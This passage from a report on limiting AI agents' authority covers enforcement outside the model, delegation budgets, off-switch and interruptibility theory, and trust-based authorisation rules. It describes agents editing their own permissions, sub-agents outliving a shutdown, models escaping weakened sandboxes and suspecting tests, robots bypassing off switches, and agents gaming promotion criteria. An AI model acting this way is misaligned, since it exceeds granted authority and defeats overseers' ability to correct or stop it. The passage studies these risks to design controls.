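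Because the decision and its enforcement are separate, the manager can change a rule once and it will apply to the banking tool, the email tool and the accounts software. The separation also creates a weakness, because an enforcement point may save time by keeping its own copy of the agent's current authority, which may be out of date. Shajari's design sets a maximum age for the copy, after which the enforcement point must refuse the action or request a fresh decision.

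The company can also keep the bank password from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. The gateway can look up the credentials only after a request has passed, and can then make the call itself. When it refuses a request, it returns an error that the agent's software cannot mistake for a result. Without a clear error, the agent might mark the bill as paid.

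The software in the UT Austin lecture ties a clerk's approval to one exact payment by computing a *digest*, a short code derived from every detail of the proposed action. Changing one digit of the bank account number changes the digest, so the approval no longer matches. The approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before making the payment, the software checks again that the facts the clerk relied on still hold, much as the harness should after a pause.

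The last step in the lecture is a receipt, which records who approved the action and what changed in the target system. The agent's account is not evidence, so if it reports paying a supplier and the bank has no such transaction, the company needs a log that the agent did not write.

### Keeping the agent away from its own rules

Some harnesses read their permissions from an ordinary file, and many agents can edit files. An agent could change its own permissions even without malice. If a clerk tells it to fix whatever is holding up the payment run, and the cause is the €500 limit, the agent might edit the limit to do as she asked. Shajari's design therefore requires the policy, the ceiling and the record of current authority to be kept where the agent cannot access them. The design cannot provide this protection itself, and its guarantees no longer apply if the agent can access the files.

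*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds a way to detect tampering. When someone registers an agent, the control software stores a digest of the agent's definition. It computes the digest again at the start of each task, and a mismatch means the definition has changed. This catches an agent that rewrote its own instructions before the task began, but misses changes the agent makes during the task.

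The agent can also influence a decision through the data that the policy uses, without changing the policy. Suppose the rule lets the agent pay any bill that the accounts software lists as "matched". If the agent is also the one that marks bills as matched, it can authorize its own payments. To prevent this, either someone else has to mark the bills, or the payment tool itself has to compare each bill with the order.

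An agent's credentials also need to match its authority. If the manager cuts the agent's limit to €100 but the agent holds a password that allows payments up to €50,000, the new limit applies only to the payment tool. Any other program with that password can still spend €50,000. The company can issue a credential that allows no more than the agent's current authority, or keep the password in the gateway. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) designs for the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the model's output. Even then, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, a stolen credential should not work from another machine, and the company should be able to withdraw access promptly.

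### Orders approved under an old limit

Hours can pass between an approval and the action, and the agent's authority may shrink in that time. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order reaches the broker, new evidence leads the control software to cut the agent's trading limit, which changes the version to 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as already approved would still send the order. An enforcement point that checks versions rejects it because its version no longer matches the current one.

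The version number follows a simple rule:

- new version = old version + 1, if the agent's effective authority has changed;
- new version = old version, otherwise.

The agent can resubmit the rejected order, and it can be approved under version 42 if it fits within the new limit.

The method is blunt, because one version number covers everything the agent may do, and any change to the agent's authority advances it. If the manager changes the invoice agent's permission to send emails, or even raises a limit, every waiting payment loses its approval. Shajari recognises that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly triggering false alarms, so that the agent's authority keeps changing and its work never gets through. Separate version numbers for different kinds of action would limit the damage, but the prototype does not have them.

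A single approval can also lapse while the agent's authority stays the same. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has received the compliance clearance it needs. If the compliance department withdraws the clearance, the limit is still $10,000 and the version number does not change. The design includes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not yet use it.

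A correct check can be out of date by the time the bank accepts the payment. The payment tool may confirm that version 42 is current and send the order, and the manager may then cut the limit just before the bank accepts it. If the version number and the payment record are in the same database, the software can compare the version and record the payment as one indivisible step. This is not possible with an outside bank whose system does not track the company's version numbers. In that case, the company can check immediately before sending, which shortens the gap between the check and the bank's acceptance but does not eliminate it.

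### When the model or its surroundings change

In the example of versions 41 and 42, nobody edited a policy. The limit fell because the evidence behind it no longer applied. Shajari makes effective authority depend on that evidence:

*effective authority* = *F*(*ceiling*, *current state*, *applicable evidence*, *supported claims*, *policy*).

The result can never exceed the ceiling. Evidence counts only if it is *valid* (genuine and in date) and *applicable* (it covers the present situation). If a company has tested its invoice agent thoroughly on bills from domestic suppliers and then starts buying from abroad, the test results are still genuine, but they are poor grounds for letting the agent pay foreign bills on its own.

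A model update has the same effect. The Security Autonomy Matrix relies on a person to reopen the decision. In Shajari's design, software identifies which permissions relied on tests of the old model and recalculates them. The company's policy might return the agent to making proposals until someone has tested the new model, or let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. If the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of update, the agent might keep all of them. The same reasoning applies when an agent changes itself, for example by storing new memories or learning a new procedure.

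Shajari built a prototype around an open-source trading program and a simulated broker, then introduced changes one at a time.

| Change or request | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries a kind of trade that nobody has authorised | The software refuses it before it reaches the broker |
| A less thoroughly tested model replaces the old one | The agent's authority narrows |
| The market enters conditions that earlier tests did not cover | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent loses live trading, until conditions return to normal |
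| The same kind of change occurs under a policy that accepts more risk | The order limit is $5,000 and live trading continues |
| Someone changes the colour theme of the dashboard | Nothing changes, and existing approvals stand |
| An order approved under version 1 arrives after version 2 takes effect | The gateway rejects it without contacting the broker |

The two policies led to different outcomes from the same evidence, so the software does not decide how much risk is acceptable. The colour-theme test is a useful control because a system that withdrew approvals after every change would also have passed the test with the old order.

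These tests are good evidence that the program does what its design specifies, but they cannot show that the design would prevent losses in a real trading firm. Shajari did not run the queue example with versions 41 and 42. The test sent an old order directly to a gateway in the same program, with no queue and no outside broker. The experimenter also supplied each change, so the tests do not measure whether a monitor would notice a market shift in time, and the old authority stays in force until one does. Shajari designed both the system and its tests, has applied for patents in the area, and did not compare the system with a well-built alternative.

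### Agents that delegate to other agents

The prototype did not test delegation, which is another way authority can spread. An agent with a long queue of bills may start *sub-agents* to share the work. *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns that a sub-task can inherit more authority than it needs and keep it longer than it should.

Suppose the invoice agent has spent €1,400 of its €5,000 daily limit when it starts three sub-agents. If each inherits a fresh limit of €5,000, the four could pay out €20,000 between them by midnight. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) prevents this by requiring that:

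- *permissions*(child) ⊆ *permissions*(parent);
- *scope*(child) ⊆ *scope*(parent);
- *budget*(child) ≤ *remaining budget*(parent);
- *expiry*(child) ≤ *expiry*(parent).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. The budgets of all sub-agents running at once must add up to no more than the parent has left. Here the three sub-agents would share €3,600, perhaps €1,200 each, leaving the parent nothing to spend. A sub-agent that needs more therefore has to get it from an independent authority.

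Software can easily determine that €1,200 is less than €3,600, but someone has to define how permissions compare before it can determine that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that such orderings differ from one field to another. It also describes delegation that holds only under certain conditions, such as within the EU, and delegation that may pass through only a fixed number of agents.

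Instructions can get lost when one agent delegates to another. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, covers cases where sub-agents are told their task but not what the user has withheld permission to do. For example, a clerk might tell the invoice agent to clear the backlog but not to pay one supplier until a dispute is settled. If the agent passes on only "pay the remaining bills", a sub-agent will follow that instruction and pay the disputed bills too. If the clerk had suspended the supplier in the payment tool, those payments would have been blocked however the instruction was worded.

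A stop must also reach the sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. The paper recommends passing the interruption down the chain and checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handover. A sub-agent that has lost its connection may not receive the signal, so *The Agent Operating System* also recommends short-lived permissions for risky actions. If a permission lasts ten minutes and only a working supervisor can renew it, a disconnected sub-agent can use it for ten minutes at most.

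### The case for enforcement outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that limits on an AI system should be enforced from outside the model. US military policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but nothing in a fielded system guarantees that a person exercises it before the system acts. If a machine can finish an action before its supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for a decision she never made. An enemy who can influence the machine's inputs may also be able to make it bypass its built-in restrictions. Oktenli cites a cyberattack in which the attackers deceived a model into treating it as an authorised exercise.

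The essay proposes three design properties. First, a mechanism outside the model should decide whether an action is authorised and enforce that decision at the point of action, ideally using hardware the model cannot control. Second, the system should pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if it receives no authorisation. Third, the machine's freedom should depend on what the action would affect. It might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit consent. The operator would deal with only four outcomes: act, hand over to a person, hold or abort.

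Enforcing controls outside the model directly addresses persuasion. An attacker may manipulate the model into treating a payment as legitimate, but the same arguments have no effect on a separate program that compares two account numbers. The approach also suits organisations that buy systems they cannot inspect, since it governs only the model's actions. The pause gives a slow supervisor time to respond, although, as with the faulty production line, inaction is not always the safer default.

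Oktenli also raises the problem of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, which the three properties do not fully solve. Tying an agent's freedom to the importance of its target helps only if some step touches an important target, so the control software also needs to remember earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that neither prompts nor access restrictions can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps, so such rules must be checked during the run.

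*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) shows how such a memory could work. The software labels data by sensitivity as the agent reads it, and the labels accumulate over the session. Once the invoice agent had opened the confidential supplier file, the software would block its email tool for the rest of the session. That would keep the agent from emailing the file to a stranger, but it would also keep it from emailing a supplier about a missing order number, so the company would have to use a separate session for that.

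### What only the model may notice

Outside checks have a limit that better engineering cannot remove. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that a monitor that checks permissions, but ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, cannot prevent leaks through a permitted channel that outsiders can see. Suppose the agent may email a supplier. One email asks for an order number, and another asks the same question but includes a competitor's prices. Without something that reads the emails, the monitor cannot tell them apart, so it must allow both or block both.

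A payment's purpose is even harder to check from outside the model. A bill for €450 may come from a known supplier, match an order and go to the right account, yet describe a new oven delivered to the purchasing manager's home. It would pass every check on amount, supplier and account. The model has read the description and may be the only part of the system able to object. Companies have long relied on this kind of restraint in people. Shajari notes that an employee may be able and formally allowed to do something and still refrain because it would be wrong in the circumstances, but does not think companies can assume the same of agents. Anthropic's constitution is more hopeful about cultivating such restraint, and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly so that Claude can act well in situations the rules failed to anticipate.

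Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts more weight on obedience. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must use only the access a task needs, and must not seek more access, hide its actions from auditors or continue after its authorisation expires. Companies that deploy the models can adjust other behaviour but cannot switch these requirements off. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the model should fail a task if it cannot be done within the rules.

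One planned test shows what trained restraint could add to a permission system. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test of whether a model that has to stop a file transfer leaves the completed steps alone. A model might try to help by moving the finished files back, though nobody asked for that and someone may already be using them. A permission system that lets the agent move files in either direction would not prevent this. However, Microsoft has not yet trained its current models on the code, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company also plans guardrails and monitoring outside the model, so it is not relying on training alone.

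Anthropic's results from November 2026 are better evidence that a model's own restraint can improve. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, though the sandbox was equally weak for all three.

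A rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, in tests designed to tempt the model. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Developers including Anthropic have found that models sometimes get round a restriction to finish the task they were given. An operator cannot adjust this tendency on demand. It changes when the developer releases a new model, and the next model could be more prone to it.

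The two sides disagree less than they might seem to. Oktenli would keep the model's own safeguards as a first layer, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats trained restraint as a first filter that leaves the outside checks with fewer bad requests to catch. Both give the outside check the final decision, so an agent acts only if the model proposes the action and the enforcement point allows it.

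The two layers together give more protection when they fail on different cases. Suppose the model accepts 3% of forged bills and the outside check misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.3% of forgeries get through. But if the outside check is a second model reading the same bill, a forgery good enough to fool one may well fool the other, and the figure could approach 3%. A check that only compares the account number with the one on file doesn't read the bill, so a more convincing forgery is no more likely to pass it.

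## What mathematical models and simulations show

Controls outside the model are more reliable if the agent has no reason to bypass them. Researchers have used game theory to work out when an agent that pursues a goal would not interfere with its own off switch. Others have simulated rules that automatically raise and lower an agent's authority.

### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which this reason disappears. In their game, a robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best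 for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. The expected value of each choice, meaning its average over the possible outcomes, is:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching off: 0;
- waiting for a person who always chooses correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

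Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. This is because such a person lets the action through only when it is good. The robot benefits from the switch because it learns something about what the person wants when they press it. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices.

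People make mistakes, however. If the person errs at a rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This falls to zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43%, after which the robot does better to switch itself off. A coin toss has an error rate of 50%, so this robot has reason to defer even to a poor judge. A more confident robot does not. If a good outcome is worth *G* with probability *p* and a bad one costs *L*, waiting pays only while

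*e* < min(*pG*, (1 − *p*)*L*) / (*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*).

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting pays while the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

In the last two rows, a robot facing a person with a higher error rate would act without asking. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off. The danger is that a robot may be more confident than its evidence justifies. If it puts the probability at 0.99 when 0.60 would be right, it will bypass a person who errs only 3% of the time.

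In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot solve this by making it as unsure as possible. Excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The calculation also assumes that asking a question does not reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it by 1, waiting in the first example is worth 5 − 14*e*, and the threshold drops from 43% to 36%.

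Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their result to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Both versions of the game are limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself.

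### Learning from being interrupted

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the outdoor boxes matter more.

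Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its environment. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. After each step, the program revises its estimate of the last action's value, based on the reward *r* and a discounted value of what comes next. Two standard methods differ in the second term:

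- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (value of the best available next action);
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (value of the next action actually taken).

Here *γ* is the discount on later rewards. Q-learning's update does not depend on whether a person forced the next action, so it is safely interruptible. Sarsa's update uses the forced action, so the robot comes to value outdoor work less. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible by having it use the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

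Their proof requires the agent to keep exploring every situation, so the button cannot work every time at first. The probability that a press takes effect has to rise gradually towards 1, for example as 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps. On that schedule, an agent would still ignore about one press in 14 after a million steps, which makes the button too unreliable for dangerous equipment. A harness can stop the agent every time, but then the proof no longer guarantees that the agent learns the best behaviour.

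It is also unclear how far the result applies to agents built on language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models uses such methods.

### When the agent's goal is wrong

Both results assume that someone has specified the agent's goal correctly. Operators need a stop most when that assumption fails. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested the reasoning behind the off-switch game on robots with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with her.)

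In Carey's model, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value the risky route has and can advise the robot. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky route whatever the person advises. Half of those cases, or 5% of the total, end in the loss of 50, which lowers the person's average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever advice she gives.

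A shutdown button does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot's calculations give it no reason to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe route and shut down any robot that takes the other route. She then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

But if the robot can take a path on which the button does not work, the loss returns. Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. When the reward was large, robots in working order shut themselves down too. When it equaled what the robot would otherwise have received, the button worked if avoiding it left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding it brought a slight gain.

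Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify, and should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This is similar to the argument for enforcement outside the model, and the detour around the button corresponds to a script that pays bills without using the payment tool. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, accepts that such errors are a real problem but points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. That is true, but people use an off switch when something else has already failed, so the switch should depend on as little as possible.

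### When the agent knows something the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that bypassing the person may be an agent's best choice even if they share the same goal and the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an assistant helps a user delete files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code written for one of the two. The user can see only which version the computer runs, and the assistant can see only which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

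| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2 to her on average. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is to run the old code without asking and ask only about the new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

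The assistant gains by bypassing her only because it cannot tell her which code it has. If it could, she would allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Asking every time would then be best. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. This is a good reason to show a clerk the bill, the order and the bank account along with the question.

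However, partly improving the person's information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its operator.

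Letting the agent choose when to ask creates a further problem. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a simple layer around an agent without changing the agent itself. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the person either leaves it alone ("trust") or prepares to correct it ("oversee"). The person can correct the action only if the agent asks and she oversees.

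Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more autonomously cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The main condition is that a single shared quantity tracks what each side gains by changing its own behaviour. Asking the person must also be a burden to the agent. They offer these conditions as a specification for designers, not as a description of existing agents.

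Overman and Bayati first tried the layer in a grid world with lava, where the simulated person could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava and completed its task with no violations. They then trained two language models, one as the agent and the other as the human supervisor, on simulated office and household tasks, and the number of safety violations fell. No people took part in either experiment. The person in the game cannot stop an agent that chooses to act without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study the agent's incentives in isolation, but an approval gate in a harness removes the agent's option to act without asking.

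*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how letting an AI decide when to ask for approval can fail. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator cannot see. The grasp is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She therefore calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow the grasp if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack topples.

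If the robot and the person both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would warn her and she would stop the grasp. Tong finds that the two can reach that understanding over repeated rounds. By the same logic, an agent that asks about everything gives no warning, because its questions don't distinguish hazards from safe actions.

### A rule that cuts authority quickly

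Game theory concerns whether an agent would accept less authority. An operator also has to decide when to reduce it, and may want software to do so when nobody is watching. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated one rule for this, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At regular intervals, the software combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

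*readiness* = 0.5 × *trust* + 0.3 × *stability* − 0.2 × *risk*.

Readiness determines which of six levels of authority the agent's condition supports. The boundaries are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, so a readiness of 0.60 supports level 3. The agent's actual level changes only in these cases:

- If readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent falls immediately to the level that its new readiness supports.
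- If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band for three intervals in a row, the agent rises one level.

Suppose an agent at level 3 has trust of 0.80, stability of 0.80 and risk of 0.20, which gives a readiness of 0.60. Then something goes wrong, and trust falls to 0.50, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.65. Readiness drops from 0.60 to 0.30 in one interval, and the agent falls straight to level 1. If readiness then returns to 0.60, the agent needs three intervals to reach level 2 and another three to reach level 3.

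Now suppose readiness falls by the same amount over five intervals. The table compares TRAP with a symmetric rule, which waits for three consecutive observations before moving authority in either direction.

| Interval | Readiness | Level that readiness supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
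| 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No single drop exceeds 0.10, so TRAP never reacts. The agent would keep its level 3 authority even if readiness fell to zero at this pace.

Shihab and colleagues ran both rules on the same 100 synthetic traces. Each trace has 100 intervals, and conditions worsen at interval 40 and start to recover at interval 60. The researchers then repeated the test with the decline spread over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. An agent has *excess authority* when its authority level is higher than its readiness supports.

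| Average result | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals before the first cut, sudden decline | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals before the first increase, once recovery starts | 10.72 | 17.14 |
| Share of those later increases granted while trust was below 0.60 | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Intervals of excess authority out of 20, sudden decline | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Intervals of excess authority out of 20, gradual decline | 15.9 to 18.9 | 9.9 to 10.3 |

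TRAP is clearly better than the symmetric rule when things go wrong suddenly. Its faster average recovery is less impressive than it looks, because it restored authority earlier on about a third of the traces and at the same time as the symmetric rule on the rest. It also restored authority more often while trust was still low. Under gradual decline, TRAP was much worse than the symmetric rule. It cut authority on only 4 of the 100 traces with the shortest decline and on none with longer declines.

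Shihab and colleagues suggest combining an immediate cut after a sharp drop with a second trigger based on the level of readiness, but they have not tested the two together. In the example above, the symmetric rule's trigger would have cut the agent's authority at the fifth interval.

Under TRAP, an agent's level also depends on its history. In an earlier study, the group constructed histories that ended with the same trust, stability and risk, but some agents finished at level 0 and others at level 3. An operator who sees "level 3" therefore cannot infer that the agent is in good condition now.

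### Promotion by correction rate

TRAP takes trust as an input, which a company can estimate from the number of corrections people make to the agent's work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses this number to decide, separately for each skill, when an agent gets more autonomy. The agent first observes, then drafts work in a sandbox where a person reviews everything, then proposes work that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring.

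Weber and Taneja measure the correction rate over a fixed number of outputs:

*correction rate* = *outputs that a person corrected* / *outputs in the window*.

After the observation stage, an agent can be promoted only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If there is a validated program for scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass its threshold. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too high or it is given work too unlike what it has seen. TRAP, by contrast, can raise an agent's authority without anyone's consent.

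A low correction rate can mean that the agent is doing well or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Suppose the invoice agent gets 10 payments wrong in every 200. A careful clerk corrects all 10, a rate of 5%. If she tires and catches only two, the rate falls to 1% and the agent appears to have improved. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the clerk catches 4 of 20 planted errors, she is finding about a fifth, so her two corrections suggest about 10 real mistakes.

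The formula has two other weaknesses. As written, it promotes an agent only if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, so an agent that needs no corrections from the start would never be promoted. And once an agent works alone, people correct it only when they notice a problem, so the correction rate is least informative at the level where mistakes do the most harm. The monitoring software then has to detect the decline.

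Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing the answers and another scoring them. It showed that their software could recover some lost quality when the topic changed, but it did not test whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

### Gates instead of a score

TRAP adds its measures together, so a good value for one can make up for a bad value for another. An agent with perfect trust, perfect stability and the highest possible risk has a readiness of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.60, which supports level 3. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that no score should be able to buy off a failed safety condition. In a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, an action goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check, or *gate*:

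*permit* = *gate*₁ AND *gate*₂ AND … AND *gate*ₙ.

A gate might require fresh data, a complete record or a qualified reviewer who can answer in time. If the software cannot determine whether an action passes a gate, the action fails that gate. If nobody is available for a required review, the action waits or stops. HiveMQ's default, by contrast, is to go ahead.

Zabolotnii compared gates with a weighted score on 174 constructed file changes by a coding agent. Half were faulty, for example because they wrote outside the permitted folder, hid a password in the code or disabled a test. The score used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a refusal threshold of 0.6, so no single warning could reach the threshold. These numbers came from the introductory example in one vendor's documentation. The score let through 56 of the 63 changes that the software should have blocked and all 24 that needed a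 person's review.

The gates blocked all 63 but at first let through 7 of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors, the gates let through none, but he tested them on the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

A weighted score with a threshold of 0.05 matched the gates on every case. Zabolotnii proves why. If each warning is simply on or off, and each is the only warning in at least one case, the two methods agree on every case exactly when

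0 < *threshold* ≤ *smallest weight*.

A single warning is then enough to refuse the action, so the score works as a set of gates. Companies that already use scores may only need to lower a threshold.

Neither the gates nor the tuned score can catch a fault that no detector flags. A model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones. Some of these misses came from flaws in the test or involved faults the detectors were not meant to catch. With those excluded, the gates missed 16 of 62 (26%). The tuned score missed the same 16, so better detectors would have helped far more than a different way of combining them.

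The contract also covers changes over time. The full version made the intended decision in all 18 scripted sequences. A version that checked only present conditions got 12 right, one that accepted approvals after the facts had changed got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always free got 16. In a further test with 72 attempted actions, a separately written program with the same features did as well as the contract. The features therefore matter, but companies can implement them without adopting this framework.

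A gate with a fixed minimum would also deal with TRAP's slow decline. If an action required a readiness of at least 0.50, the agent in the earlier table would lose permission at the second interval, however gradually its readiness had fallen.

### What synthetic traces and idealised agents leave out

The agents in the off-switch games calculate expected values from known probabilities. A language model may or may not behave as if it did the same, and nobody can directly read the probability it assigns to an action being good. The games show that overconfidence and uninformative requests weaken the case for deferring, but predicting whether a particular model will accept a stop requires testing that model.

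TRAP's delay of zero intervals is the time from a change in the measurements to the cut in authority. As in Shajari's trading tests, it excludes the time needed to notice that something is wrong. If a forger deceives the invoice agent, trust stays high until someone finds the fraud, so even a rule that responds immediately to changes in trust will cut the agent's authority weeks late.

The simulated traces also stay the same whatever the rule does, whereas in practice a cut in authority affects what happens next. For example, an invoice agent that may only propose payments can no longer lose money by itself, but it also produces no evidence of how well it would pay bills alone. An agent that recognised the conditions for promotion might behave well only until it met them, but none of the traces includes such an agent.

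TRAP's levels are not tied to actual permissions, so an interval of excess authority counts the same whether the agent could read a file or empty a bank account. None of these simulations measured the problems refusals cause in a working company, such as late payments or queues of waiting requests.

The games also treat the person's error rate, *e*, as fixed. If an agent asks more often, its reviewers may pay less attention to each request, which would raise *e*. In the first example, deferring is worth 4.6 at an error rate of 10% but −0.3 at 45%, where the robot would do better to switch itself off. Experiments are needed to find where real reviewers fall in that range.

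## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

In the off-switch games, whether an agent should defer to a person depends on how often that person is wrong. Several experiments in 2026 measured error rates for the everyday decision of whether to let an agent carry out a particular action. A reviewer can err by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a safe one. Both rates matter because a reviewer who blocks everything allows no dangerous actions but makes the agent useless.

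Most of these experiments involve coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. One wrong command can delete a project or send its passwords to a stranger. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an automated reviewer that answers its coding agent's requests for approval in the user's place.

### How Anthropic's auto mode works

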